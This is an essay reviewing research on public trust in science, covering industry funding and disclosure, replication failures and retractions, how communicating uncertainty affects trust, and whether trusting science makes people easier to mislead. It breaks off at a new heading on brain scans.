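In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes were a cause, and promised to fund research led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and advised by scientists with no stake in the industry. Their research committee funded work at respected universities, but much of it did not address whether smoking causes disease. Funding this research allowed the companies to say for decades that the question was still open. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt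 is our product." In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking.

Tobacco industry money was also associated with very different conclusions about passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful (29 of 31), compared with 13% of the rest (10 of 75). The money may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies may have chosen scientists who already doubted the harm. But the public would have been misled either way, because the industry could make a minority view look much more common than it was.

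Tobacco is an extreme case because the companies were defending a product that kills many of its users, whereas a drug company may have a medicine that works. *Provide proactive reproducible analysis transparency with every publication* argues that withheld findings on tobacco smoke and global warming undermined trust in industry-funded research generally. If so, honest companies are trusted less because of what dishonest ones did.

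### Does disclosure help?

In the Annenberg survey, 84% of Americans said that when they decide whether to believe a finding, it is important that the scientists disclose their funders. Disclosure seems to give readers the information they need to correct for bias, but it can also change how the person with the conflict of interest behaves.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. The table shows the approximate averages.

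| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may also feel freer to mislead someone they have warned.

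Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict but were more likely to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later. This pressure may affect a patient sitting opposite a doctor but probably not someone reading a trial report at home.

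Other experiments suggest that disclosure works better when advisers risk punishment or can avoid the conflict. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when people could also punish advisers. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and then gave better advice.

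Like these last advisers, researchers who run trials have reputations to protect and reviewers who may object. But they can't always turn down company money. Besley and colleagues note that industry pays for roughly two-thirds of American research and development, and that much sound research would not happen without it.

Disclosures are also often too vague to be useful. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 explained what the sponsor had done. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors state the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. That would help a specialist, but someone who knows only that a company paid for a trial, or that a company makes the chatbot they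 are using, still can't tell how far to discount what they read.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

Independent partners make company research look fairer, at least when the partner is a campaigning organisation. Besley and colleagues did not test whether such partners also make the research more reliable, and respectable partners can serve as cover, as the tobacco companies' scientific advisers did. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Outside funders may have restrained the companies, or they may have chosen trials whose outcome was less certain.

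**Registration** requires researchers to state publicly, before a trial begins, which outcome they will use to judge the treatment. This prevents them from quietly switching to a more flattering outcome and lets others see if the results are never published. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since treatments may also have become harder to improve on. But because these trials were publicly funded, the drop suggests that company money is not the only source of flattering results.

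**Open data** let outsiders redo the analysis. In 2001, researchers funded by the drug company now called GSK reported that the antidepressant paroxetine worked and was generally well tolerated in adolescents. In 2015, an independent team reanalysed the trial's data and found that the drug was no better than a placebo and had serious harms that the original article had not made clear. Tijdink and colleagues cite this trial, known as Study 329, as evidence that registration is not enough without the original protocols and data on individual patients. Data sharing is still rare. Of the 409 industry-funded trials in the analysis of highly cited research, 359 made their full protocol available, but only five were classed as having data available to others.

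Open science practices may not remove the public's suspicion of company research, even if they make the research better. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Open science and public trust in science*, surveyed 504 Germans and ran an experiment with 588 more. People tended to trust research more when scientists shared their materials, data and code, although the experimental results were less consistent. The researchers found no evidence for their hypothesis that openness would reduce the loss of trust caused by private funding.

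## Do failed replications, retractions and fraud lower trust?

People trust researchers and their field less after learning that many of the field's findings did not hold up, and telling them about reforms usually restores little of the lost trust. But most people have never heard of these failures, and surveys of the general public show little lasting decline in trust.

### What people have heard

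A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the result is the same. A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of an article because of honest error or misconduct. Research misconduct means inventing data, altering them or copying other people's work.

In 2015, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated 100 published studies and confirmed only a third to a half of the findings, depending on the definition of success. Researchers found similar problems in medicine, economics and biology, and many began to talk about a replication crisis.

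*The “replication crisis” in the public eye* (Mede, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) found that more than 75% of 1,008 Germans interviewed by telephone in August 2018 had not heard of failed replications in the field they were asked about. The true share may be higher, because people sometimes think they recognise news they have never come across.

The interviewers then asked everyone what such failures mean. Only 17.9% agreed that they show "you cannot trust science and research", while 65.0% thought that replication shows scientists check the quality of their work. The interviewers may have encouraged this favorable view, since they began the interview by explaining that repeating studies is a normal part of research.

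### Thirty-nine studies out of 100

Experiments can show how people react when they do hear the news. *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) reports five studies that Wingen, Berkessel and Englich first published in 2020. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, 271 participants guessed how many of the project's 100 findings had replicated. The average guess was 61, and people who guessed higher tended to trust psychologists more (r = 0.33).

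In the next study, 269 people read that the number was 39, 61 or 83, then rated their trust in the psychological science community from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 4.63 among those who read 39 and 5.26 among those who read 83, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 31st. A third study, with 297 people, found almost the same gap (0.48).

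These figures probably overstate the harm. People expected about 61 successful replications, so reading that there were 83 was good news and may have raised their trust. Trust was only 0.22 standard deviations lower among people who read that there were 39 than among those who read that there were 61, a difference that could be due to chance.

### From one scientist to all of science

A failed replication also lowers trust in the original researchers. According to Mede and colleagues, *Replication Crisis = Trust Crisis?* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2020) found that people rated a study as less credible, and the researchers behind it as less trustworthy, when another team could not repeat the result. A successful replication can help them. In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, respondents who had to choose cared more about whether a result was certain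 and repeatable than whether it was exciting.

People seem to limit their distrust of a field sensibly. Anvari and Lakens (2018) found that learning about psychology's low replication rate reduced trust in its past research but not its future research. It is less clear whether distrust spreads to other fields, because Wingen and colleagues asked only about psychologists.

Some people do draw conclusions about all of science from failed replications. In the German survey, supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD agreed more strongly that failed replications show science cannot be trusted. The difference was 0.76 points on a five-point scale after the researchers controlled for age, education and other differences. AfD supporters were not reliably more likely to have heard of the failures. Mede and colleagues suggest that these supporters may use the replication crisis as an argument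 to discredit science.

### Telling people about reforms

Psychologists responded to the crisis by registering their plans before collecting data and sharing data and materials. Wingen and colleagues tested whether hearing about this repairs trust. All participants in the table below read that 39 of the 100 findings had replicated, and some also read additional information. Each study recruited new people, so scores are comparable only within a study.

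| Study | What participants read besides the 39 | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Nothing more | 4.66 |
| Third | Psychology has since become more open | 4.80 |
| Fourth | Nothing more | 4.76 |
| Fourth | Hidden differences between people or procedures were to blame | 4.80 |
| Fourth | Bad research practices were to blame | 4.45 |
| Fifth | Nothing more | 4.35 |
| Fifth | Reforms followed, but a new project replicated only 41 of 100 | 4.32 |
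| Fifth | Reforms followed, and a new project replicated 83 of 100 | 4.54 |

None of the additions raised trust significantly. Even the invented news that 83 findings now replicated raised it by only 0.15 standard deviations compared with no further information. Each group had about 90 to 100 people, too few to rule out small benefits. The fourth study found that people trusted psychologists less when failed replications were attributed to bad practices rather than hidden differences. This fits the evidence that people who distrust scientists tend to doubt their conduct more than their skill.

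Reform messages can even backfire. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms, and list three possible reasons:

- participants were unpleasantly surprised that scientists did not already work this way;
- the reform text opened with replication failures, whereas the other texts opened with the history of psychology;
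- the reforms seemed too weak.

The second reason would mean that a flaw in the experiment produced the result. The first would be harder for scientists to avoid, because announcing that they now share their data reveals that they didn't before.

A longer explanation may work better. *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* reports an experiment in which 390 people watched a seven-minute video about the crisis and its causes. Half also saw three and a half minutes on reforms, including changes in journals, funding, hiring and teaching. This group trusted psychologists slightly more (0.26 standard deviations). They also trusted current findings more (5.3 out of 7, compared with 5.0), but trusted findings from before the crisis less (3.7, compared with 4.4). A video that only put people in a good mood would probably have raised trust in both current and older findings.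 The participants had volunteered for a study and answered right after the video, so the gain might be smaller among people with less interest in science, or short-lived.

Reforms matter much more to people's opinion of an individual scientist. Altenmüller and colleagues had 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg, who described the reforms and said he would adopt many, some or none of them. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, when he expressed no doubts about his earlier work.

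| Rating | No reforms | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.00 | 5.01 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 3.44 | 4.65 | 4.84 |
| Credibility of his future research | 2.83 | 4.26 | 4.22 |

The scientist benefited no more from promising many reforms than from promising some. Much of the gap between promising and refusing may come from the harm of refusing, because a scientist who explains why a safeguard is useful and then declines to use it looks as if he has something to hide. A second study found that accepting reforms helped and rejecting them hurt.

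### The climate emails

In November 2009, someone published thousands of emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fraud, though some criticised the researchers for not being open enough.

Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) compared national surveys from before and after the 2009 release of the Climategate emails and found that Americans had lost some trust in scientists as a source of information about global warming. The loss was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than other sources on the subject. The emails may have contributed to the loss, but so may the worsening economy and a decline in news coverage of climate change.

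General confidence in science hardly changed after either the emails or the psychology project. Lupia and colleagues compiled General Social Survey figures from 2000 on, and the only sharp fall came in 2022, long after both events.

The experiments are consistent with this calm once one allows for how few people hear such news. Suppose a quarter of the public learns of the replication crisis, which is about the most the German survey allows, and that each of them loses 0.22 standard deviations of trust. The average loss across the population is then

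0.25 × 0.22 ≈ 0.055 standard deviations

If 40% of people had a great deal of confidence in scientists before, about 38% would have it afterwards. An ordinary survey could easily miss a two-point drop. The drop would be even smaller if people who lost trust in psychologists lost less trust in scientists generally.

### "Science in crisis" in the news

How journalists report these problems also makes some difference. Communication researchers Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Yotam Ophir had people read different kinds of science news. According to The Journalist's Resource, trust in scientists was highest among those who read about discoveries and lowest among those who read that science is in crisis. Ophir and Jamieson called the effect of stories about problems "adverse, if small", and no type of story significantly changed support for science funding. They recommend stories that follow scientists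 as they investigate a problem, so that readers see the correction as well as the failure.

Readers' existing trust affected how they interpreted the bad news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *How News Coverage Affects Public Trust in Science* reports that trusting readers who thought the problem stories were typical of science were more likely to believe that science corrects itself. Distrustful readers who thought so were less likely to believe it. Trusting readers may see an exposed error as proof that the checks work, while distrustful readers may wonder how many errors remain hidden.

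### Retractions as proof of censorship

The same split appears in reactions to retractions. *They Only Silence the Truth* (Abhari and Horvát, 2025) studied tweets about the two most widely shared retracted articles on COVID-19. One had linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted, to more deaths among patients. People who saw the article as a political attack on Trump shared its retraction widely and treated it as vindication.

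The other article claimed that COVID-19 vaccines caused harm. Journals usually leave a retracted article online with a clear label, but according to SciCommBites, this publisher did not. Many users and the article's own authors suspected political censorship, and some took the retraction as evidence that the claims were true. Both groups judged the retraction by whether they liked the original finding. Abhari and Horvát did not measure trust, and people who tweet about retractions are probably more partisan than most.

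In an experiment by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2024), people saw simulated Twitter feeds in which a news outlet retracted a false story. The retraction improved the accuracy of readers' beliefs more than third-party criticism did, but slightly lowered their trust in the outlet. Journals may face the same trade-off, although readers expect different things of journals and news outlets.

Papers written by AI could make all these failures more common. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, note that an early system, The AI Scientist, could produce a complete machine-learning paper for under $15. They expect such tools to flood the literature and erode trust, but this is a forecast, not a measurement of public opinion. The German survey suggests that poor papers could accumulate for years before most people heard about them. Sobkowicz argues that high levels of trust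 reported in surveys can hide slow damage to science, which might end in a sudden collapse. He concedes that nobody has yet developed reliable warning signs.

### Should trust fall?

Many scientists worry about any loss of trust, but someone who learns that a field is less reliable than they thought *should* trust its findings less. How much less depends on how good replications are at detecting the truth. Suppose that they confirm 80% of true findings and, by chance, 5% of false ones. If *t* is the share of findings that are true, then

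share that replicate = 0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

On these assumptions, a replication rate of 61%, as people expected, implies that about 75% of the psychology findings are true, and a rate of 39% implies about 45%. A reader who expected the higher rate should therefore lower their estimate of the share that are true by about 30 percentage points. By comparison, a drop of about 0.3 points on a seven-point trust scale does not look like an overreaction, though trust ratings and estimates of how many findings are true measure different things.

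The calculation concerns findings, not the researchers who produced them. A field that repeats its own studies and publishes the embarrassing results gives the public some evidence of its honesty, but also a reason to doubt its older articles. Participants who watched the longer video drew roughly this distinction. It would also be a mistake to apply psychology's replication rate to other sciences. A parent who refuses a booster because psychology experiments failed to replicate is using evidence about one field to judge another that has different methods and regulators.

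The weak response to good news is harder to defend. If only 39 successful replications lower trust because they are evidence of unreliability, 83 after reform should restore much of it, but in the fifth study they did not. Some caution is reasonable, since the good news came from the same field that had got so much wrong. Wingen and colleagues still reject keeping quiet about failures, because they consider silence unethical and likely to lower trust even more if the public finds out.

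## Does admitting uncertainty or error raise or lower trust?

Scientists who say how unsure they are usually neither lose nor gain much trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared statements with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect.

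An average near zero can hide real differences, because scientists can admit several kinds of thing. A health agency that recommends a vaccine booster might make any of these admissions:

| Admission | Example | Usual effect on trust | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | "It prevents 60% of infections (range 50% to 70%)" | Little or none | Strong |
| A vague doubt | "There is some uncertainty about this figure" | A loss, mainly of trust in the figure | Fairly strong |
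| Disagreement among experts | "Some of our advisers oppose the booster" | Often a loss | Fairly strong on direction, weak on size |
| A past error | "We overstated how long protection lasts" | The agency may seem more honest but less expert | Weak |

Refusing to admit any doubt carries a risk too. In several experiments, scientists who sounded certain lost more trust than humble scientists gained.

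### Ranges and vague doubts

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group read only that figure. A second group also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

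Across this and three further experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. A drop of 0.15 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.55 to about the 29th. Trust in the people behind the number fell less, by 0.03 standard deviations after the range and 0.21 after the vague statement.

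A range may lower trust less than a vague statement because it tells readers how wrong the number could be. The range for unemployment extended only about 5% either way, but "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to imagine the size of the error. People who read the vague statement did think the number was more uncertain than people who read the range.

Yet the width of the range made little difference to readers' trust. In the second experiment, doubling the width did not significantly change trust in either the number or its source. In the third, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Trust in that figure held up when they also read "range between 17,000 and 215,000", but fell when they read "±99,000", which means the same thing. The plus-or-minus sign did not significantly lower trust in the fourth experiment, so the difference between the two formats may not be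 reliable.

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some readers also saw that the new rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered questions trusted the figure and the statisticians about equally with and without the range. This should reassure statisticians who worry about their reputations, but it is less encouraging for calibrated trust (trust that follows how reliable the source is), because the range included 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all.

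A larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern with smaller effects. In spring 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement reliably lowered trust in the people who had produced the number, by 0.12 points.

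Their second study, of 2,309 British adults, included a forecast of 591 deaths a day. Giving a range as wide as 371 to 1,081 did not reduce trust in the forecast or its source. But participants who saw the range considered the forecast no more uncertain than those who didn't see it did, perhaps because many of them skimmed past it. Kerr and colleagues found no case in which expressing uncertainty raised trust.

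Ranges usually don't lower trust, but there are exceptions. Kerr and colleagues cite a 2020 American experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. Most of the experiments here concerned official statistics, and people may react differently when a doctor gives them a range for their own risk. The advice to give a range rather than a vague warning is still well supported. Many chatbots display a vague warning, a standing notice that they can make mistakes.

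### When experts disagree

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications reporting 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It counts an effect as positive if uncertainty made people believe a message more, find it more credible or become more willing to follow it. The table shows how many publications found positive or negative effects overall. It omits publications that found no effect, as well as effects limited to certain people.

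| Kind of uncertainty | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range or probability | 7 | 0 |
| A known gap in knowledge | 6 | 7 |
| A reminder that science may change | 2 | 1 |
| Disagreement among experts or studies | 0 | 17 |

The count of seventeen to none does not show how large the effects were, and many of the experiments had very small samples. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles and found that disagreement made attitudes only slightly less favourable (−0.12 standard deviations) and had no reliable effect on credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by a barely detectable 0.09 standard deviations.

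Disagreement differs from other uncertainty because it gives people evidence against the claim. In the earlier booster example, a second body that had run its own trial agreed with the health agency, which quadrupled the odds that the booster was worth having. That body endorses 80% of good boosters and 20% of bad ones, so it fails to endorse 20% of good ones and 80% of bad ones. If it disagrees with the agency, a parent who was 90% sure after the agency's endorsement (odds of 9 to 1) should lower the odds to

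9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%

A parent who becomes less confident after hearing about the disagreement is therefore being reasonable, unless the disagreement is presented misleadingly, as when a news story gives one dissenter as much space as a thousand specialists. Gustafson and Rice describe experiments from 2013 and 2015 in which such coverage of vaccine safety made people more doubtful about vaccines and more likely to think scientists were divided.

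People also seem to dislike conflict between experts more than ignorance among them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which people found experts less credible when half said that aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all agreed that the matter was uncertain. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports a similar result for whether red meat causes cancer. Conflicting messages reduced trust in scientists, and more so when researchers or studies contradicted each other than when a single source changed its advice.

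The effect of disagreement among experts depends on the subject and the audience. In an experiment with 2,247 Americans, reported in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), disagreement had some negative effects when the subject was climate change, but not when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. In a 2014 experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen, greater agreement among experts increased support for an environmental policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not. People who distrusted scientists may have taken near-unanimity as a sign of collusion. But in the 27-country experiment on climate change, a consensus message worked best on people with little trust in climate scientists, so it is unclear how common this suspicion is.

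### A penalty for arrogance

Scientists can also show doubt in how they talk about themselves. Psychologists define intellectual humility as awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing this trait in scientists affects trust in them, in five studies with 2,034 people.

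In the first study, people who thought scientists were humbler also thought they were more trustworthy (r = 0.62). Liberals saw scientists as considerably humbler than conservatives did. The correlation between humility and trustworthiness could mean that people who like scientists rate them highly on everything, so the next three studies varied how humble a fictional scientist seemed.

Participants in the second study read about Susan Moore, who was researching treatments for long COVID. In one version of the article, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A control version described only her research. The third study followed the same plan with a psychologist who studied why people should talk across political divides. The fourth concerned a climate scientist who studied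 plant-rich diets, and had no control version. Here are the average ratings, with trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Study and rating | Arrogant | Control | Humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: trustworthiness | 5.62 | 6.17 | 6.43 |
| Second: belief in the research | 4.45 | 5.00 | 4.85 |
| Third: trustworthiness | 5.33 | 5.98 | 6.46 |
| Third: belief in the research | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.54 |
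| Fourth: trustworthiness | 5.30 | – | 6.28 |
| Fourth: belief in the research | 4.17 | – | 4.62 |

In the second study, participants rated the arrogant scientist 0.55 points less trustworthy than the control. They rated the humble scientist only 0.26 points more trustworthy than the control, a difference that could be due to chance. The arrogant description therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two. People probably assume a scientist is fairly humble unless they hear otherwise, so describing one as humble adds little trust.

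Humility did earn a significant bonus of 0.48 points in the third study, though the penalty for arrogance was still larger, at 0.65. The bonus may have been larger in that study because the psychologist recommended listening to opponents, which a humble person seems more likely to do. In all three experiments, arrogance damaged the scientists' perceived benevolence and integrity more than their perceived expertise.

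A scientist's humility affected belief in the research less consistently than it affected trust in the scientist. People believed a humble scientist's findings more than an arrogant one's, but never significantly more than those of a scientist in the control version. Humility also affected what people did in the fourth study, in which 36% of those who read about a humble scientist asked for information about switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% of those who read about an arrogant one.

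A scientist cannot arrange for a colleague to praise their humility in every news story. In the fifth study, Koetke and colleagues therefore tested what scientists could say for themselves. A sample of 679 people, matched to the census, read an interview with a scientist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. The scientist expressed humility in one of three ways or not at all:

| What the scientist talked about | Trustworthiness | Belief in the research |
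|---|---|---|
| No limits (control) | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility, such as changing their mind or sharing credit | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

None of the three had a significant effect on trustworthiness (P = 0.052), perhaps because the ratings were already close to the top of the scale. But talking about the limits of the methods or results significantly reduced belief in the research. The scientist who discussed the limits of the results had the highest average for trustworthiness and the lowest for belief, about half a standard deviation below the control.

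Readers who learn that a result may not apply to everyone have a good reason to believe it less, though Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire. Scientists who want people to judge the evidence correctly should welcome the change, which is a problem mainly for those who want people to act on the finding.

### Scientists who criticise their own work

A second team, Altenmüller and colleagues, also found that sounding certain lowers trust. Besides testing promises of reform, they tested how people react when researchers doubt their own earlier findings. In one experiment, 288 people read an interview with a fictional Dr Kugler about an old study of his. Depending on the version, he called the results definite, called them preliminary, or did not say how sure he was.

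Participants rated Dr Kugler's integrity and benevolence at an average of 4.23 out of 6 when he called his results definite, 4.79 when he said nothing about his certainty and 5.00 when he called them preliminary. His expertise averaged 4.56, 5.10 and 5.14. On every measure, his ratings were significantly lower when he claimed certainty, but expressing doubt was not significantly better than saying nothing. The sample was mostly students and 81% women, but the results match the American studies of humility, which makes the loss of trust from overconfidence one of the firmer findings here.

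Admitting an actual mistake may be riskier. In an earlier experiment that Altenmüller and colleagues describe, a science blogger admitted overgeneralising a result in a post. Readers then thought the blogger had more integrity and benevolence but less expertise. Dr Romberg, the psychologist in the experiment on reforms, did not seem less expert to readers when he said his old results were probably not quite right. He explained that he now knew more about research methods, which may have made him look more skilled, whereas the blogger's mistake may have looked careless and likely to recur.

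Admitting uncertainty can involve the same trade-off between seeming honest and seeming competent. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information and Subsequent Treatment Decision Making?* cites a study in which 66% of participants found a source more honest when it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers, but notes that this can also make it seem less competent to some people. Most people already think scientists are competent but are less sure of their honesty, so many scientists could benefit overall from admitting uncertainty. It is much less certain that an agency whose error made people ill would benefit from admitting it, because the mistakes in these experiments harmed nobody.

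### The reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks did not protect the general public from the coronavirus, but that health workers needed them. On 3 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people to wear cloth face coverings in public places where it was hard to keep their distance. It cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

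People could explain the change in mask advice in two ways, with different consequences for trust. Officials may have learned something new, in which case they had been wrong but honest. Or they may have played down the value of masks to save them for hospitals, in which case they had misled the public for a good cause, and people might wonder what else they would play down. The original advice encouraged the second explanation, because it was hard to see why masks would help a nurse but nobody else.

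No survey isolates the effect of the reversal. Pew's April 2020 survey, taken about three weeks after the CDC changed its advice, found confidence in scientists at 87%, the highest in the series. The reversal therefore cannot have caused a large immediate loss of confidence, unless people rallying behind experts in an emergency hid it. Republican confidence fell steeply later in the pandemic, but the reversal was only one of many disputes in that period. In *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased through the COVID-19 pandemic*, 33% of 2,035 people said their trust in scientists had risen since the pandemic began, 7% said it had fallen and 60% reported no change. However, people do not always remember accurately how much they used to trust someone, and the question was not about masks.

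Experiments give better evidence that reversals can lower trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a 2021 experiment in which reminders that COVID-19 data and advice had changed, including advice about masks, lowered the credibility of experts. The loss was smaller when people were first shown a message explaining that change is expected and is a sign of scientific progress. But changing advice does not always lower trust. In a 2020 experiment by Lyons and colleagues, medical experts lost no credibility when the recommended course of antibiotics changed. This may be because antibiotic advice was not political and had not disrupted anyone's life.

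Admitting uncertainty seems to help most when it comes before bad news. In a 2022 experiment by Batteux and colleagues, participants read either a certain or an uncertain statement from a government representative about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. The uncertain statement did not necessarily lower trust at first. When participants later learned that the vaccine worked less well than the representative had said, trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had read the uncertain statement. A 2024 study by Dries and colleagues also found that communicating uncertainty protected against a loss of trust when the evidence changed.

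This protection is promising but not guaranteed. In a Spanish experiment about an imaginary flu outbreak, people trusted the health ministry less when it expressed uncertainty, even when it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks. Gretton and Mastroianni also know of no research on what happens when officials express uncertainty repeatedly, as they had to during the pandemic. Still, if Adams had said in February 2020 that nobody yet knew whether masks protected the public, and that hospitals needed the available supply, the April advice would not have contradicted him.

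## Can trust in science make people easier to mislead?

People who trust science are more likely to believe a false story when it cites scientists than when it doesn't, while people who distrust science tend to believe false stories whatever the source. Trust in science therefore seems to protect people from misinformation, but much less so when the misinformation looks scientific.

The online physician who opposes the booster might cite a laboratory study and talk about lymphocytes. A parent who distrusts scientists may ignore these details, but one who trusts scientists and cannot check the study has some reason to take the physician more seriously because of them. This gives anyone who wants to mislead that parent a reason to sound scientific.

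### The Valza virus

O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracín (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, tested whether trust in science makes people easier to mislead, in experiments with American adults. The first two, with 532 and 472 people, used an invented story in which a government laboratory created the "Valza virus" and covered it up. The third, with 605 people, used a story from real websites claiming that genetically modified food causes tumours and that the company Monsanto had hidden the danger. The websites relied on an animal study that a journal had since retracted. In each experiment, a random half of participants read a version that cited scientists and their research, and the rest read similar claims from activists.

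Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how true, credible and convincing the article was. The table shows the estimated average ratings for people with trust in science one standard deviation above and below the mean.

| Experiment | High trust, scientists cited | High trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (virus) | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
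| Second (virus) | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Third (modified food) | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

Across the three experiments, citing scientists raised belief by 0.50 standard deviations among people with high trust (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.75). That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. Among people with low trust, the increase was only 0.06, which could be due to chance.

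Yet people with high trust never believed a story more than people with low trust did. In the first experiment, they were one point more sceptical when the story cited activists, but only 0.05 points more sceptical when it cited scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Misplaced Trust* is wrong to report that people who trust science believed the versions that cited scientists more than people who don't trust it did. Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, read the results more accurately, concluding that trusting science has some benefit even in these experiments.

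Citing scientists also made trusting readers more willing to spread the story about modified food. An estimated 78% of them voted to email it to a class on current events when it cited scientists, and 49% when it cited activists. Among people with low trust, about 90% voted to send it whichever source it cited. However, someone might vote to send a dubious article because it would make a good class discussion. In the second experiment, whose sample was designed to represent the American population, the effect of citing scientists on sharing did not depend significantly on trust.

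The way the researchers measured trust may explain part of the pattern. Their questionnaire had three statements favourable to science and five unfavourable ones. Someone who strongly agreed with all eight, perhaps without reading them, would score

(3 × 5 + 5 × 1) / 8 = 2.5

In the first experiment, this score is almost exactly one standard deviation below the mean, so that person would count as having low trust. They would probably also agree that the story was credible, whichever version they saw. The first two experiments excluded people who failed an attention check, but a survey error made the check unusable in the third. Careless answers could explain why people with low trust seemed to believe every version of the story, but they cannot easily explain why citing scientists swayed people with high trust.

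Also, those people may not have made a mistake. A virologist is more likely than an activist to know where a virus came from, so a reader with no other information should give the virologist's claim more weight. The experiments used only false stories, so they cannot show whether trust in science makes people's judgements less accurate overall.

### Brain scans and meaningless equations

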